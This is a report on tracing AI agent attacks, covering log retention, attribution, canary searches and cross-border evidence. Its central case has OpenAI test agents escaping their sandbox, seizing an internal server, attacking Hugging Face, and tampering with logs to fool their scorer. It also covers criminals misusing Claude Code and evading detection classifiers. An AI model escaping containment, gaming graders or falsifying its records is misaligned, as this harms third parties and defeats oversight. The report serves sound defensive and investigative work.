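Storage is the smallest cost of keeping text logs. Suppose a vendor handles a billion calls a day and stores 20 kilobytes of new text for each. Thirty days of logs take up 600 terabytes, and six months take up about 3,700. At two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping six months of logs instead of thirty days raises the bill from $12,000 a month to about $73,000, which is little for a company of that size. Storing screenshots could multiply the bill many times.

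Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less data. The same logs that would expose "Daniel" also contain medical questions, legal drafts and private letters from people who have harmed nobody. Someone who steals all the logs gets six times as much data if they are kept for six months instead of 30 days.

Csernatoni and Pawlak report that a badly configured database at the social network Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses and private messages between agents. Leaked tokens damage attribution as well as privacy, because a thief may be able to use them to act in an agent's name. A log should therefore identify which token an agent used without ever storing the token itself.

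Vendors can reduce the risk by keeping different fields for different periods. They could delete the text after 30 days and keep the account, time, instance and a hash of each message for six months. If a victim later produced the exact message, the vendor could check it against the hash. This check fails if the operator's software changed even one character before sending the message, so hashes can't fully replace the text. Vendors can also restrict who reads the logs. Anthropic says that only a small group of approved reviewers can open retained conversations, through a controlled process, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

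### Saving selected records quickly

A preservation order makes a company save particular records while investigators obtain the authority to read them. It is a middle course between keeping everything for six months and deleting everything after 30 days. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a government agency require certain communication and computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without first going to a judge. Whether the act covers an AI vendor may depend on the service the vendor offers.

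In the dating-app case, police could have sent such a request on 14 March, as soon as they had identified the session. The vendor would have copied that session and the account's login records and deleted everything else as usual, so honest customers would have lost almost no privacy. Police could have made a broader request earlier, such as for all sessions that mentioned an engineer called Daniel, but the vendor would then also have kept sessions from novelists writing about a character like him.

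Victims and dating apps also need a way to start the process, because police may take days to read a report. A vendor could let them place a short hold on logs, perhaps for seven days, and disclose nothing until police confirm the request. It would have to limit how many holds one person can place, or someone could use them to force the vendor to keep a rival's data.

The EU's AI Office supervises some AI systems under the AI Act. The Omnibus now lets it order the companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check whether they are obeying the act. Information collected under these powers may be used only for the purposes of the act, so the power is poorly suited to helping police find a fraudster.

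Even if the vendor has stored nothing, a court order can help while the agent is active. Anthropic's zero-retention terms allow the company to retain data where the law requires it, so a court could presumably order it to start recording one suspect account and capture evidence of the agent's next attack.

### How logs fail in practice

Shared credentials are a common weakness. If a company runs 40 agents on one access key that 12 employees know, the vendor's log can identify the company but not which agent acted or who started it. Giving each agent its own key and recording which employee started it would take little work, and would let the company trace the action to both.

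If a sub-agent keeps no record, the trail breaks in the middle. Had Amara's shopping agent left none, investigators would have had the gift-card order but not the web page that led to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains in which nobody has clearly assigned responsibility, and that systems rarely verify these links cryptographically. They describe a model, ARIA, that records every delegation between agents as a separate, verifiable link. It would work only to the extent that the organisations in the chain used it.

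Some logs exist, but nobody can find them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. A company could test its logs in an afternoon by picking one action that an agent took three weeks ago and asking an employee who wasn't involved to reconstruct it.

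Logging fails most seriously when the suspect controls the log. An operator who runs a model on his own machine can delete its records. Storing logs in the customer's cloud creates a milder version of the problem. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer controls the encryption keys and access to the logs, and misuse alerts go to the customer rather than to Anthropic's staff. This works well if a bank wants to catch a dishonest employee, but if the bank's managers are behind the misuse, they get the warning and hold the evidence. Regularly sending hashes of the log to an outsider would at least reveal that the managers had changed it. To recover the original entries, investigators would need a second copy that the managers could not delete.

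## Tracing an attack from the evidence it leaves

When an agent carries no identifier and its operator holds the only complete log, investigators have to work backwards from what the attack left on the victim's machines. Security specialists have traced human hackers this way for decades, often successfully, but their methods rely partly on human habits that agents don't have.

### From traces to a name

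Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital's booking system and copies patient records. The hospital's security staff start by collecting traces, such as server logs, files the intruder left behind and the network addresses it used. They should copy these before they rebuild the servers, because rebuilding destroys evidence.

They then compare the traces with those of earlier attacks. If the stolen records went to a rented server that was also used against a dental clinic in May, the same attacker probably carried out both attacks. Shared code or the same unusual sequence of steps would strengthen the link. Security companies often give such a group of attacks a number or a nickname long before they know who is behind it. Grouping attacks helps because an attacker who was careful at the hospital may have been careless at the clinic, for example by renting the server with a card in their own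 name.

Finding out who holds the card usually requires a court order, so police or intelligence agencies tend to take over at this point. They can also use informants, intercepted messages and knowledge of who would want the data.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's 2015 article *Attributing Cyber Attacks* divides attribution into three questions: how the attack was possible, what the attacker's wider operation looks like, and who is behind the attack and why. They treat attribution as a matter of degree, which depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have, and the political stakes.

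Investigators should therefore state how sure they are. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in 2018, uses three levels of confidence. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Confidence | State of the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More than half points to one party, but there are significant gaps | The intruder used a known group's favourite tool, which anyone can download |
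| Moderate | Clear and convincing, with only circumstantial support for alternatives | The intruder also used a server that the group had rented before |
| High | Beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative | The payment records lead to a man whose laptop contains the stolen files |

Each confidence level applies to only one claim. Investigators can be highly confident that the same attacker hit both the hospital and the clinic and still have no idea who it was.

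### How long public attribution takes

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) records publicly reported attacks and who blamed whom for them. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Its *Attribution Tracker* measures the time from the start of an attack to each public attribution, using attributions recorded since 2022. Most attributions come within four months, but a significant number come much later, some after 50 months or more.

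The average lag is falling, but part of the fall may be because the slowest attributions of recent attacks aren't in the figures yet. An attack that began a year ago can't yet have a lag of 50 months. EuRepoC warns that new attributions of old operations could still change the averages. It also counts every attribution separately, so an attack that five governments blame on Russia counts five times.

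These lags include the time before the victim noticed anything, the investigation, and any wait before someone chose to speak. EuRepoC does not separate these stages, but it distinguishes kinds of attribution. Attackers' own claims, which require no investigation, tend to come sooner than official statements and criminal charges. So do unofficial statements, such as leaks by officials. Official statements usually come with less public evidence than criminal charges do, so preparing proof for publication probably explains little of their delay.

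The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea gives a rough idea of how the time divides between reaching a conclusion and bringing charges. Malicious software disrupted computers during the opening ceremony on 9 February. On 24 February the Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies, so officials had reached their main conclusion in about two weeks. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The rest of the time went on identifying individuals, building a case and deciding when to announce it, but outsiders can't determine how long each took.

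A designer who wants to deter operators should record the dates of both the private and the public identification, since only the public one can influence other would-be offenders.

### What changes when an agent does the work

The US guide ranks an attacker's habitual methods as the most important clue, because people find habits harder to change than tools. Human hackers work regular hours, repeat the same typing mistakes and favour certain commands. Analysts have used such details to guess an attacker's time zone or recognise one they had seen before.

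An agent's traces contain much less of this. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack on it between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to the forensic timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Major steps came at all hours, so their timing showed no working day from which to guess a time zone.

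Agents do have habits, but these come from the model and the software around it, which many attackers may share. Suppose a certain way of naming files appears in 80% of one group's attacks and 4% of everyone else's. Before noticing it, investigators put the chance that this group attacked the hospital at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Finding it multiplies the odds by 80/4, or 20, which raises the probability to 69%. If the file names instead come from a popular model and appear in half of everyone else's attacks, finding them multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which raises the probability to 15%.

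Shared attack software weakens the evidence in the same way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using ARTEX and similar agent frameworks, which were designed to test a system's defences. Unrelated attackers who use the same framework may follow much the same steps.

A reused server is still a good clue, but attackers may have less reason to reuse one. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Someone who can work that fast can build new infrastructure for each victim.

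Two cases from November 2026 show what investigators can still learn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed a system that Google calls exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compares software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, and writes and launches an attack without human help. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

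Google calls the attackers Russian-speaking, based on Russian comments in the code, but names no group or state. One comment is an instruction to put API keys, the passwords for paid services such as AI models, in a configuration file and not in a chat. The comment suggests that the system was written for someone who reads Russian. It doesn't show where that person lives, and whoever ran the system may not have written it. The keys would be a better lead, because a vendor can look up the account behind a key. But exploit_agent also uses models on the attackers' own machines, for which no vendor has records.

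The other case involves a single operator in Taiwan, whose system of twelve specialised agents targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, an investigation by a security company, confirms that the operator broke into universities and emergency services and took medical data. An analyst used to human attackers could easily have mistaken the operation for the work of a team, because it involved so many specialised roles and countries.

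The choice of victims was also misleading, because analysts often infer an attacker's motive from the targets, and here the agents made some of the choices themselves. The operator had asked not to be bothered, and the agents skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as out of scope. Acronis could not tell whether the operator had any affiliation, and presumes the aim was money.

This operator built the system with help from commercial models, but those models refused to carry out attacks, so the operator switched to local models altered to remove such refusals. The commercial vendors may therefore have records of the operator even though they never processed the attacks.

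Automated attacks can also be noisy. Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed (Fortune, 2026), and failed attempts leave records too. In SC Media, the security executive Nicole Carignan calls today's AI-enabled malware noisy and easy to see, but expects attackers to get better at hiding it. Noise helps a victim notice an attack and work out what happened, but it may not help identify the operator. Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the intruder did from more than 17,000 recorded events, but still did not know who had sent it.

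### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents built on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosted data related to the test. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, and it had not intended the attack.

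The timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders link it to the test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July |
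| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's systems, the first confirmed compromise |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads responders to the test, and they begin stopping it |
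| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face's investigators had an unusual advantage because, while stopping the attack, they recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. They could then match the logs with records from Hugging Face's platform.

But the logs were too long to read by hand, and the commercial models that Hugging Face first tried would not analyse them. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. Hugging Face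 does not say how long the refusals delayed the analysis. Investigators can avoid this delay by testing a suitable model before they need it. Running the model on their own machines also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from reaching another company.

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so both suggestions were wrong. However, Hugging Face had correctly noticed that the attacking system seemed to be built on software for security research.

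On 20 July, OpenAI matched the attack to its own agents after asking Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI had found them in files from an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had stored data and tools. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by trying to warn the victim.

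The credentials alone were not conclusive, since two intruders might have stolen or found the same ones. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. The agents had got into the storage account with a password that was already public, so another intruder might have used it too. The server name was harder to explain as a coincidence. Together, the three clues left little doubt about the source of the attack, and OpenAI could check them against its own records of what the agents had done.

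### Where the nine days went

Tracing the attack took nine days, from the first compromise on 11 July to the match on 20 July. The attack itself lasted two days. Hugging Face's disclosure came three days after it ended, OpenAI's alert three days after that, and the match a day later. Other counts differ because they use other dates. Tom's Hardware gives about ten days, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts a week from the end of the attack.

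The best chance to save time was probably on 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was a victim. If Hugging Face had replied with a list of the server names and outside accounts it had found, OpenAI could have searched its own systems for them that day. A match would have cut the tracing time to six days. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the server name and the storage account, but neither company has said when Hugging Face found them.

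Hugging Face could also have sent such a list privately to the main AI companies between 13 and 16 July. It had reason to suspect one of them, because the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, and CyberGym, another security test. Few people other than those running the tests would want the solutions. A canary, a recognisable signal in a file the agents were likely to read, would have given the companies something even more exact to search for.

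OpenAI might have made the connection without help. It knew by 5 July that agents in its security tests had taken over an internal server, and eleven days later Hugging Face described an attack by agents that seemed to use security-research software. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such an alert would have been more valuable than any faster trace, though OpenAI is judging a system it expanded after learning what to look for.

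After the alert on 19 July, the companies needed only a day to make the match, so little time could have been saved at that stage. But the alert was partly luck, because it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, the match could have taken much longer.

Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems by 13 July, but the delay mattered because agents in OpenAI's tests were still active on 19 July. A victim can shut an agent out, but only someone who controls the agent or its access to a model can stop it from attacking others.

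Nine days is also closer to a best case than a typical one. The operator was a large company that kept records, contacted the victim and admitted responsibility a day after the match, none of which a criminal would have done. An agent identifier would probably not have helped, because the agents broke in with other people's credentials.

### Speed against accuracy

An investigator who relied on account names alone might have accused the people whose credentials the agents had found. Some attackers plant such false trails, called false flags. In the days after the Olympics attack, security researchers found similarities with the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. A month later, the security firm Kaspersky showed that one of the strongest links to North Korea was a forgery. Someone had copied a record of programming tools from North Korean malware into the malware used in the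 attack, and it didn't match the rest of the program.

AI makes this kind of forgery easier. An operator who speaks no Russian can ask a model to write every comment in Russian, so comments like those in exploit_agent are weaker evidence than they would have been ten years ago. Investigators should give more weight to clues that are hard to fake, such as payments, and to clues the attacker didn't know about.

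Agents can also falsify evidence without being told to mislead investigators. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack and told Forlini that the agents had put a lot of work into tampering with logs of their own actions. The agents did this so that the test's automated scorer would accept their solutions as honest. OpenAI found that the tampering it observed had not changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Still, investigators shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its actions, and a copy of the log that the agent can't access is useful even if the operator is honest.

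Early accounts of the attack were wrong about the number of agents and their aim. In its forensic timeline of late July, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face described a single agent that had tried to steal the test's solutions. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the independent review found about 700 agents had taken part, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two. The review also found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

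Neither correction changed the conclusion about who was responsible. The companies had reached that conclusion by 21 July, but the number of agents and their motive were not established until late August. Investigators can therefore publish a well-supported finding about the operator while other details are still uncertain, as long as they say which ones.

Waiting to attribute an attack can also prevent serious mistakes. Schneier suggests that this attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. On 16 July a Chinese model would have fitted Hugging Face's description quite well, because many unrestricted open models are Chinese. Hugging Face said only that it didn't know which model was responsible. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, praises the company for stating the right degree of certainty about the damage while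 still assessing it.

Stating a confidence level lets people act early without accusing anyone too soon. Low confidence is enough to ask a vendor to preserve a log, because a mistaken request does almost no harm. Moderate confidence can justify suspending an agent for a day. Naming or punishing a person should require high confidence, because a mistake would harm someone innocent. In the OpenAI case, two matching credentials would have been enough to pause the tests, and the companies could have waited for the server name before telling the public.

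## Finding the account and the person behind the agent

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly because it contacted the victim. A scammer won't do that, so investigators need another way to connect what the victim sees with the vendor's log. Chocron and colleagues propose that the police, or another authorised body, put a canary, such as an unusual code, in something the agent is about to read. The vendor would then search its log for the canary.

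### From a message to an account

In the dating-app case, the police could have started on 10 March, the day the teacher reported the fraud. The protocol has four steps.

The first step is to inject the canary. The teacher sends "Daniel" one more message, perhaps mentioning a parcel with the reference RMA-7T4Q19. To answer her, the agent's software has to pass the text to the vendor's model. In the second step, the police note when "Daniel" read the message and send the reference and a narrow time window to every participating vendor, because they don't know whose model the agent uses. Each vendor then searches the sessions that were active in that window. In the last step, a vendor that finds matches returns a ranked list of sessions and their accounts. It can suspend an account itself or give the details to the police under legal process. The vendor does not share unrelated sessions.

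If this had worked on the first day and the vendor had closed the account the next morning, a "Daniel" who struck daily would have taken $64,000 from eight people instead of $96,000 from 12.

The agent must still be active, and the police must be able to reach it. They can easily reach a chatbot that answers messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there, for instance on the next server in a range it is scanning. A wrong guess wastes time but incriminates nobody, because the agent never reads the canary.

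An agent may still be traceable after it has stopped. Chocron and colleagues count any long passage as a canary if it is unique within the window, so something the teacher wrote on 2 March could serve as one, as long as the vendor still has the log.

### Exact codes and patterns of meaning

The parcel reference is a lexical canary, which a vendor finds by searching for an exact string of characters. A random code almost never turns up in another customer's session. In tests with operators who did nothing to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and in the responses of practice websites. Codes on ordinary web pages sometimes didn't reach the model, because browsing software strips out parts of a page or summarises it. A voice agent could also mishear a code.

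Lexical canaries therefore suit careless operators, such as the firm whose customer-retention agent harasses people. Someone determined to hide can defeat them, so Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries for that case. A semantic canary is a feature of a text's meaning or style, such as an angry tone or an unusual choice of subject. The vendor looks for it with a classifier, a small model that scores each session for each pattern.

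Many people write angrily, so a single pattern like that can't identify anyone. The police pick *k* patterns at random from a long list and keep their choice secret from the operator. The vendor reports any session that contains at least *m* of them. The list for conversations had 30 patterns, so there are 142,506 ways to choose five.

An invented example shows how to choose *m*. Suppose each pattern occurs by chance in 10% of ordinary conversations, and the classifier recognises a planted pattern 85% of the time. If the patterns are independent, planting five gives these results.

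| Patterns required | Chance of finding the agent | Ordinary conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 99.99% | 41% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 97% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 44% | 0.001% |

If all five are required, the classifier has to succeed every time, so it misses the agent more than half the time. Requiring only one flags 40% of conversations.

### How often the search succeeds

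Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on three kinds of agent. One chatted with people in conversations that an AI model wrote for the experiment. Another collected web pages, and the third tried to break into 15 practice websites to find a hidden code. The table gives the results with five planted patterns. An informed evader knows the whole list of possible patterns but not which five the police chose.

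| Agent | Patterns required | Found, no evasion | Found, uninformed evader | Found, informed evader | Ordinary sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Without evasion, all three searches find about 96% to 97% of marked sessions, but the web search also flags roughly one in nine ordinary pages. Requiring all five patterns reduces the share of ordinary pages flagged to 2.0%, but it also reduces the share of marked pages found to 86.3%.

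Informed evasion weakens the conversation search most, which is bad for victims of scams like "Daniel". Web pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so a pattern tends to survive somewhere, but a short message has fewer places where one could survive.

Evasion also makes the evader's agent less effective. In a separate test on conversations with nine planted patterns, informed evasion reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. It also more than doubled the length of the messages reaching the agent and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. An agent posing as a suitor will be less convincing if it loses the name of the teacher's late husband. The effect on the hacking agent was larger, with its success rate falling from 39% to 17% with six planted patterns and from 31% to 9% with seven. These tests used more patterns than the table does, so they don't show how much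 less effective an agent would become if its evader pushed recovery down to 19%.

An evader who also knew how many patterns the police had planted and how many the vendor required could escape completely, but only by giving up 84% of ordinary conversations. With 300 targets, "Daniel" would lose about 250.

The figures for hacking and web agents are less reliable than those for conversations. The false-positive rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In both settings, the marked examples were longer than the ordinary ones. Chocron and colleagues did not control for this difference, which gave the classifier more text to work with. The conversations were synthetic, and real customers may write differently. A vendor should measure false matches on its own traffic before relying on these numbers.

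### Two hundred wrong matches for one right one

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches when the vendor searches many sessions. In conversations, a method that planted nine patterns and required six for a match found 79% of marked sessions and wrongly flagged 0.20% of the others. If 100,000 sessions are active in the time window and one of them is "Daniel", the vendor should expect about 200 false matches. Even if "Daniel" is on the list, a match picked at random has about a 0.5% chance of being "Daniel".

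With 500 sessions in the window, the same search produces one false match on average. The vendor can get closer to 500 sessions by narrowing the window, which requires accurate clocks, or by first excluding sessions that can't be "Daniel", such as those that only write code.

The police can also send a second probe, with a fresh set of patterns planted in another message, and the vendor keeps only the sessions that match both times. If the two results are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million.

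| Sessions in the window | Rule | Chance of finding "Daniel" | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | One probe | 79% | 200 |
| 500 | One probe | 79% | 1 |
| 100,000 | Two probes, both must match | 62% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | Three probes, at least two must match | 89% | 1.2 |

Three probes do better than two here because a single miss no longer lets "Daniel" escape.

This assumes that errors on the two probes are independent, which is probably too generous. A novelist whose characters show many of the listed patterns may match whichever ones the police choose. If 5% of the sessions that falsely match the first probe also match the second, ten false matches remain instead of 0.4. Misses can repeat too, since software that garbled one message may garble the next. But many innocent sessions will have ended before the second probe, which removes them without any classifier.

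False matches waste reviewers' time and intrude on people's privacy. A reviewer would need 33 hours to read 200 sessions at ten minutes each, longer than the 24-hour limit for stopping "Daniel", and nearly all of those sessions would belong to people who had harmed nobody. A single match among 200 justifies at most saving the log. Suspending an account should wait for a second probe or some other evidence.

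A search that finds nothing proves little, because the vendor may have missed the session or the agent may use a vendor that doesn't take part.

### When the vendor notices first

A vendor that recognises misuse in its own log already has the session and the account, so it doesn't need a canary. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and demand ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

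Anthropic banned the accounts, but its report does not give the date of the first misuse or the ban. The month is also uncertain, because The Hacker News (2025) places the operation in July, while Anthropic later reported identifying it in June. Since the attacker was active for about a month, the time from first misuse to ban was probably several weeks. At 17 victims a month, each week of delay would mean about four more victims.

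The later report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives part of a timeline. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it considers a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. The report does not include the date the misuse began, so the full delay is unknown here as well.

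An agent can do a lot in ten days. In Anthropic's example of one intrusion, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent at most ten minutes on it. The attackers had also posed as security testers and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, so a smaller campaign might have lasted longer.

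More recent cases also suggest delays of weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who operated for about three weeks on one stolen key and a campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so ordinary misuse may end sooner. The company banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week, using automated safeguards and human investigators.

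A vendor can sometimes act before anyone suffers harm. People who run propaganda campaigns use the model to plan and write them before publishing, and Anthropic closed several such operations before they had built an audience. It found another, a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside researchers. Canaries would provide more precise tips, and they matter most for agents that the vendor's own systems miss, as those systems might miss "Daniel".

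### From the account to a person

The information in an account depends on what the vendor asked for when the customer opened it. An email address reveals almost nothing, since anyone can create one in a minute. A phone number or payment card leads to another company that may know who the customer is. An identity document gives a name directly.

Any of these can belong to somebody else. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, got through their identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later use. The criminal also lured people into completing a genuine identity check and then took over their verified sessions, so a check that works as intended can still identify a victim instead of the person using the account.

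Vendors could reduce this problem by checking identity again when an account's use changes sharply. If a customer in Lyon who used to send 50 requests a day suddenly sends 50,000 from another country, the vendor could ask for a new photo of the account holder before it accepts more. Someone who had bought the verified account would probably fail this check. Honest customers would rarely face it, so it would bother them less than strict checks for everyone.

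Payments leave two trails. One leads from the vendor to whoever paid for the model, and in the dating-app case it led to the cousin. The other leads from the victim to whoever received the money. This second trail is usually more useful, because a scammer can pay a small monthly bill with a borrowed card but still has to collect the teacher's $8,000 somewhere. The case is much stronger if the same person appears on both trails. The extortionist asked for Bitcoin, whose transfers are public but carry no names. Investigators would look for the point where he exchanged it for ordinary money, because many exchanges check identities.

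Offenders also make mistakes. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report ran an elaborate system for harvesting passwords but exposed the address of his server. In another case, Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese espionage group as computing students at a university in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company. An account that someone uses for months can contain far more information about them than the sign-up form.

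### Stolen and resold access

When an attacker runs an agent on a stolen key, the account holder is a victim too. The vendor's log lists a real company and its address, but the account details don't identify the person giving the agent its orders. The hacktivist behind the month-long campaign rotated between stolen keys and blended his traffic with that of their owners. When another attacker broke into an AI company, he automatically switched from his own keys to the company's.

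The vendor should therefore ask the account holder about the activity before treating them as a suspect. If the company says it has never run a hacking tool, and its software normally calls the model from a single data centre, the key is probably stolen. Cancelling the key takes seconds and stops the agent, but it also stops the company's own software until the company installs a new key. An attacker with a stock of stolen keys can switch to another, so the vendor should also look for other keys used from the same network addresses. This may expose the whole stock at once.

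Resale adds people between the account and the operator. Thieves often sell keys through brokers to resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when it stops working. If the man behind "Daniel" bought his access this way, the log would show the key's owner, and investigators would have to trace the key through the thief, the broker and the reseller to reach him. Only the reseller might know who he is, and a reseller of stolen goods has little reason to keep records.

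The buyer may not know which model he is using. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic login details. If "Daniel" had run on that service, his operator would have named Anthropic as the vendor in good faith, and a search of Anthropic's log would have found nothing. This is another reason to send a canary request to every vendor.

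### Getting records from another country

The vendor, the phone company and the operator are often in different countries, and police can't usually force a foreign company to hand over records. Traditionally, they request them under a mutual legal assistance treaty. If French police want an American vendor's records, the request goes through the French justice ministry to the US Justice Department, which asks an American court for an order, and the answer comes back the same way. When the European Commission proposed faster rules in 2018, it said this process took ten months on average.

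The US CLOUD Act of 2018 helps American investigators by requiring American companies to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. It also allows agreements under which a partner country's authorities can send American companies orders for data related to serious crimes without going through the Justice Department each time. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The act sets no general deadline for companies to respond. Partner countries can't use the agreements to target Americans or people in the United States.

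Since 18 August 2026, authorities in 26 EU member states have been able to send binding orders for data directly to a company's office or representative in another member state, as ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today* explains. The company has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

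| Route | Who asks whom | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty request | One government asks another | About ten months on average |
| CLOUD Act agreement | A partner country's authorities ask an American company | No general deadline |
| EU order | A judge or prosecutor asks a company in another member state | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |

Emergencies are imminent threats to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure. An agent disabling a hospital's computers would qualify, but a romance scam normally would not.

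Ten days is still slow compared with how fast an agent acts, and a trace may need several orders in a row. Suppose all the companies in the dating-app case were in the EU but outside the police's own country. The police identify the session on 14 March and order the vendor to hand over the account details. The vendor can take until 24 March, the day the operator abandons his phone number. A second order, to the phone company, can take until 3 April, and a third, to the internet provider behind a login address, until 13 April. That is seven weeks sooner than the 2 June identification in the original example. Three treaty requests, at ten months each, would take two and a half years. Police can save more time by sending orders in parallel and by having companies preserve records at the start.

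The EU orders don't cover banks or payment services, so the payment trail, often the best one, still depends on older procedures. They do cover communication, storage and processing services, which probably includes a vendor that stores its customers' conversations, but the summary does not mention AI models. A company can also object that an order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country. According to ComplexDiscovery, the rules for conflicts with American law were still unsettled a week before the start date. Most member states had also not finished passing the necessary national laws. In *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026), the law firm Houthoff found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the start date.

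### Robocalls and the 24-hour rule

American phone companies already run a fast system for tracing illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that often carry scams. Under the TRACED Act of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies, has appointed an industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, to do the tracing.

A trace begins with one suspicious call, which may be reported by the police or received on a number that exists only to attract scammers. The group asks the carrier that delivered the call which company passed it on. It then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the carrier where the call started and the customer who made it. Bercu (2025), who heads the group, told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that the chain can include half a dozen carriers or more, and that a trace that once took months now takes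 hours or days. FCC rules give each carrier 24 hours to answer, according to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), so a trace through six carriers would take six days if each used its full 24 hours.

In spring 2025, police in West Virginia were investigating an anonymous threat against a rural high school and didn't know which carrier to contact. The group found the carrier within hours, which helped the police establish that the call wasn't local and reunite the students with their families.

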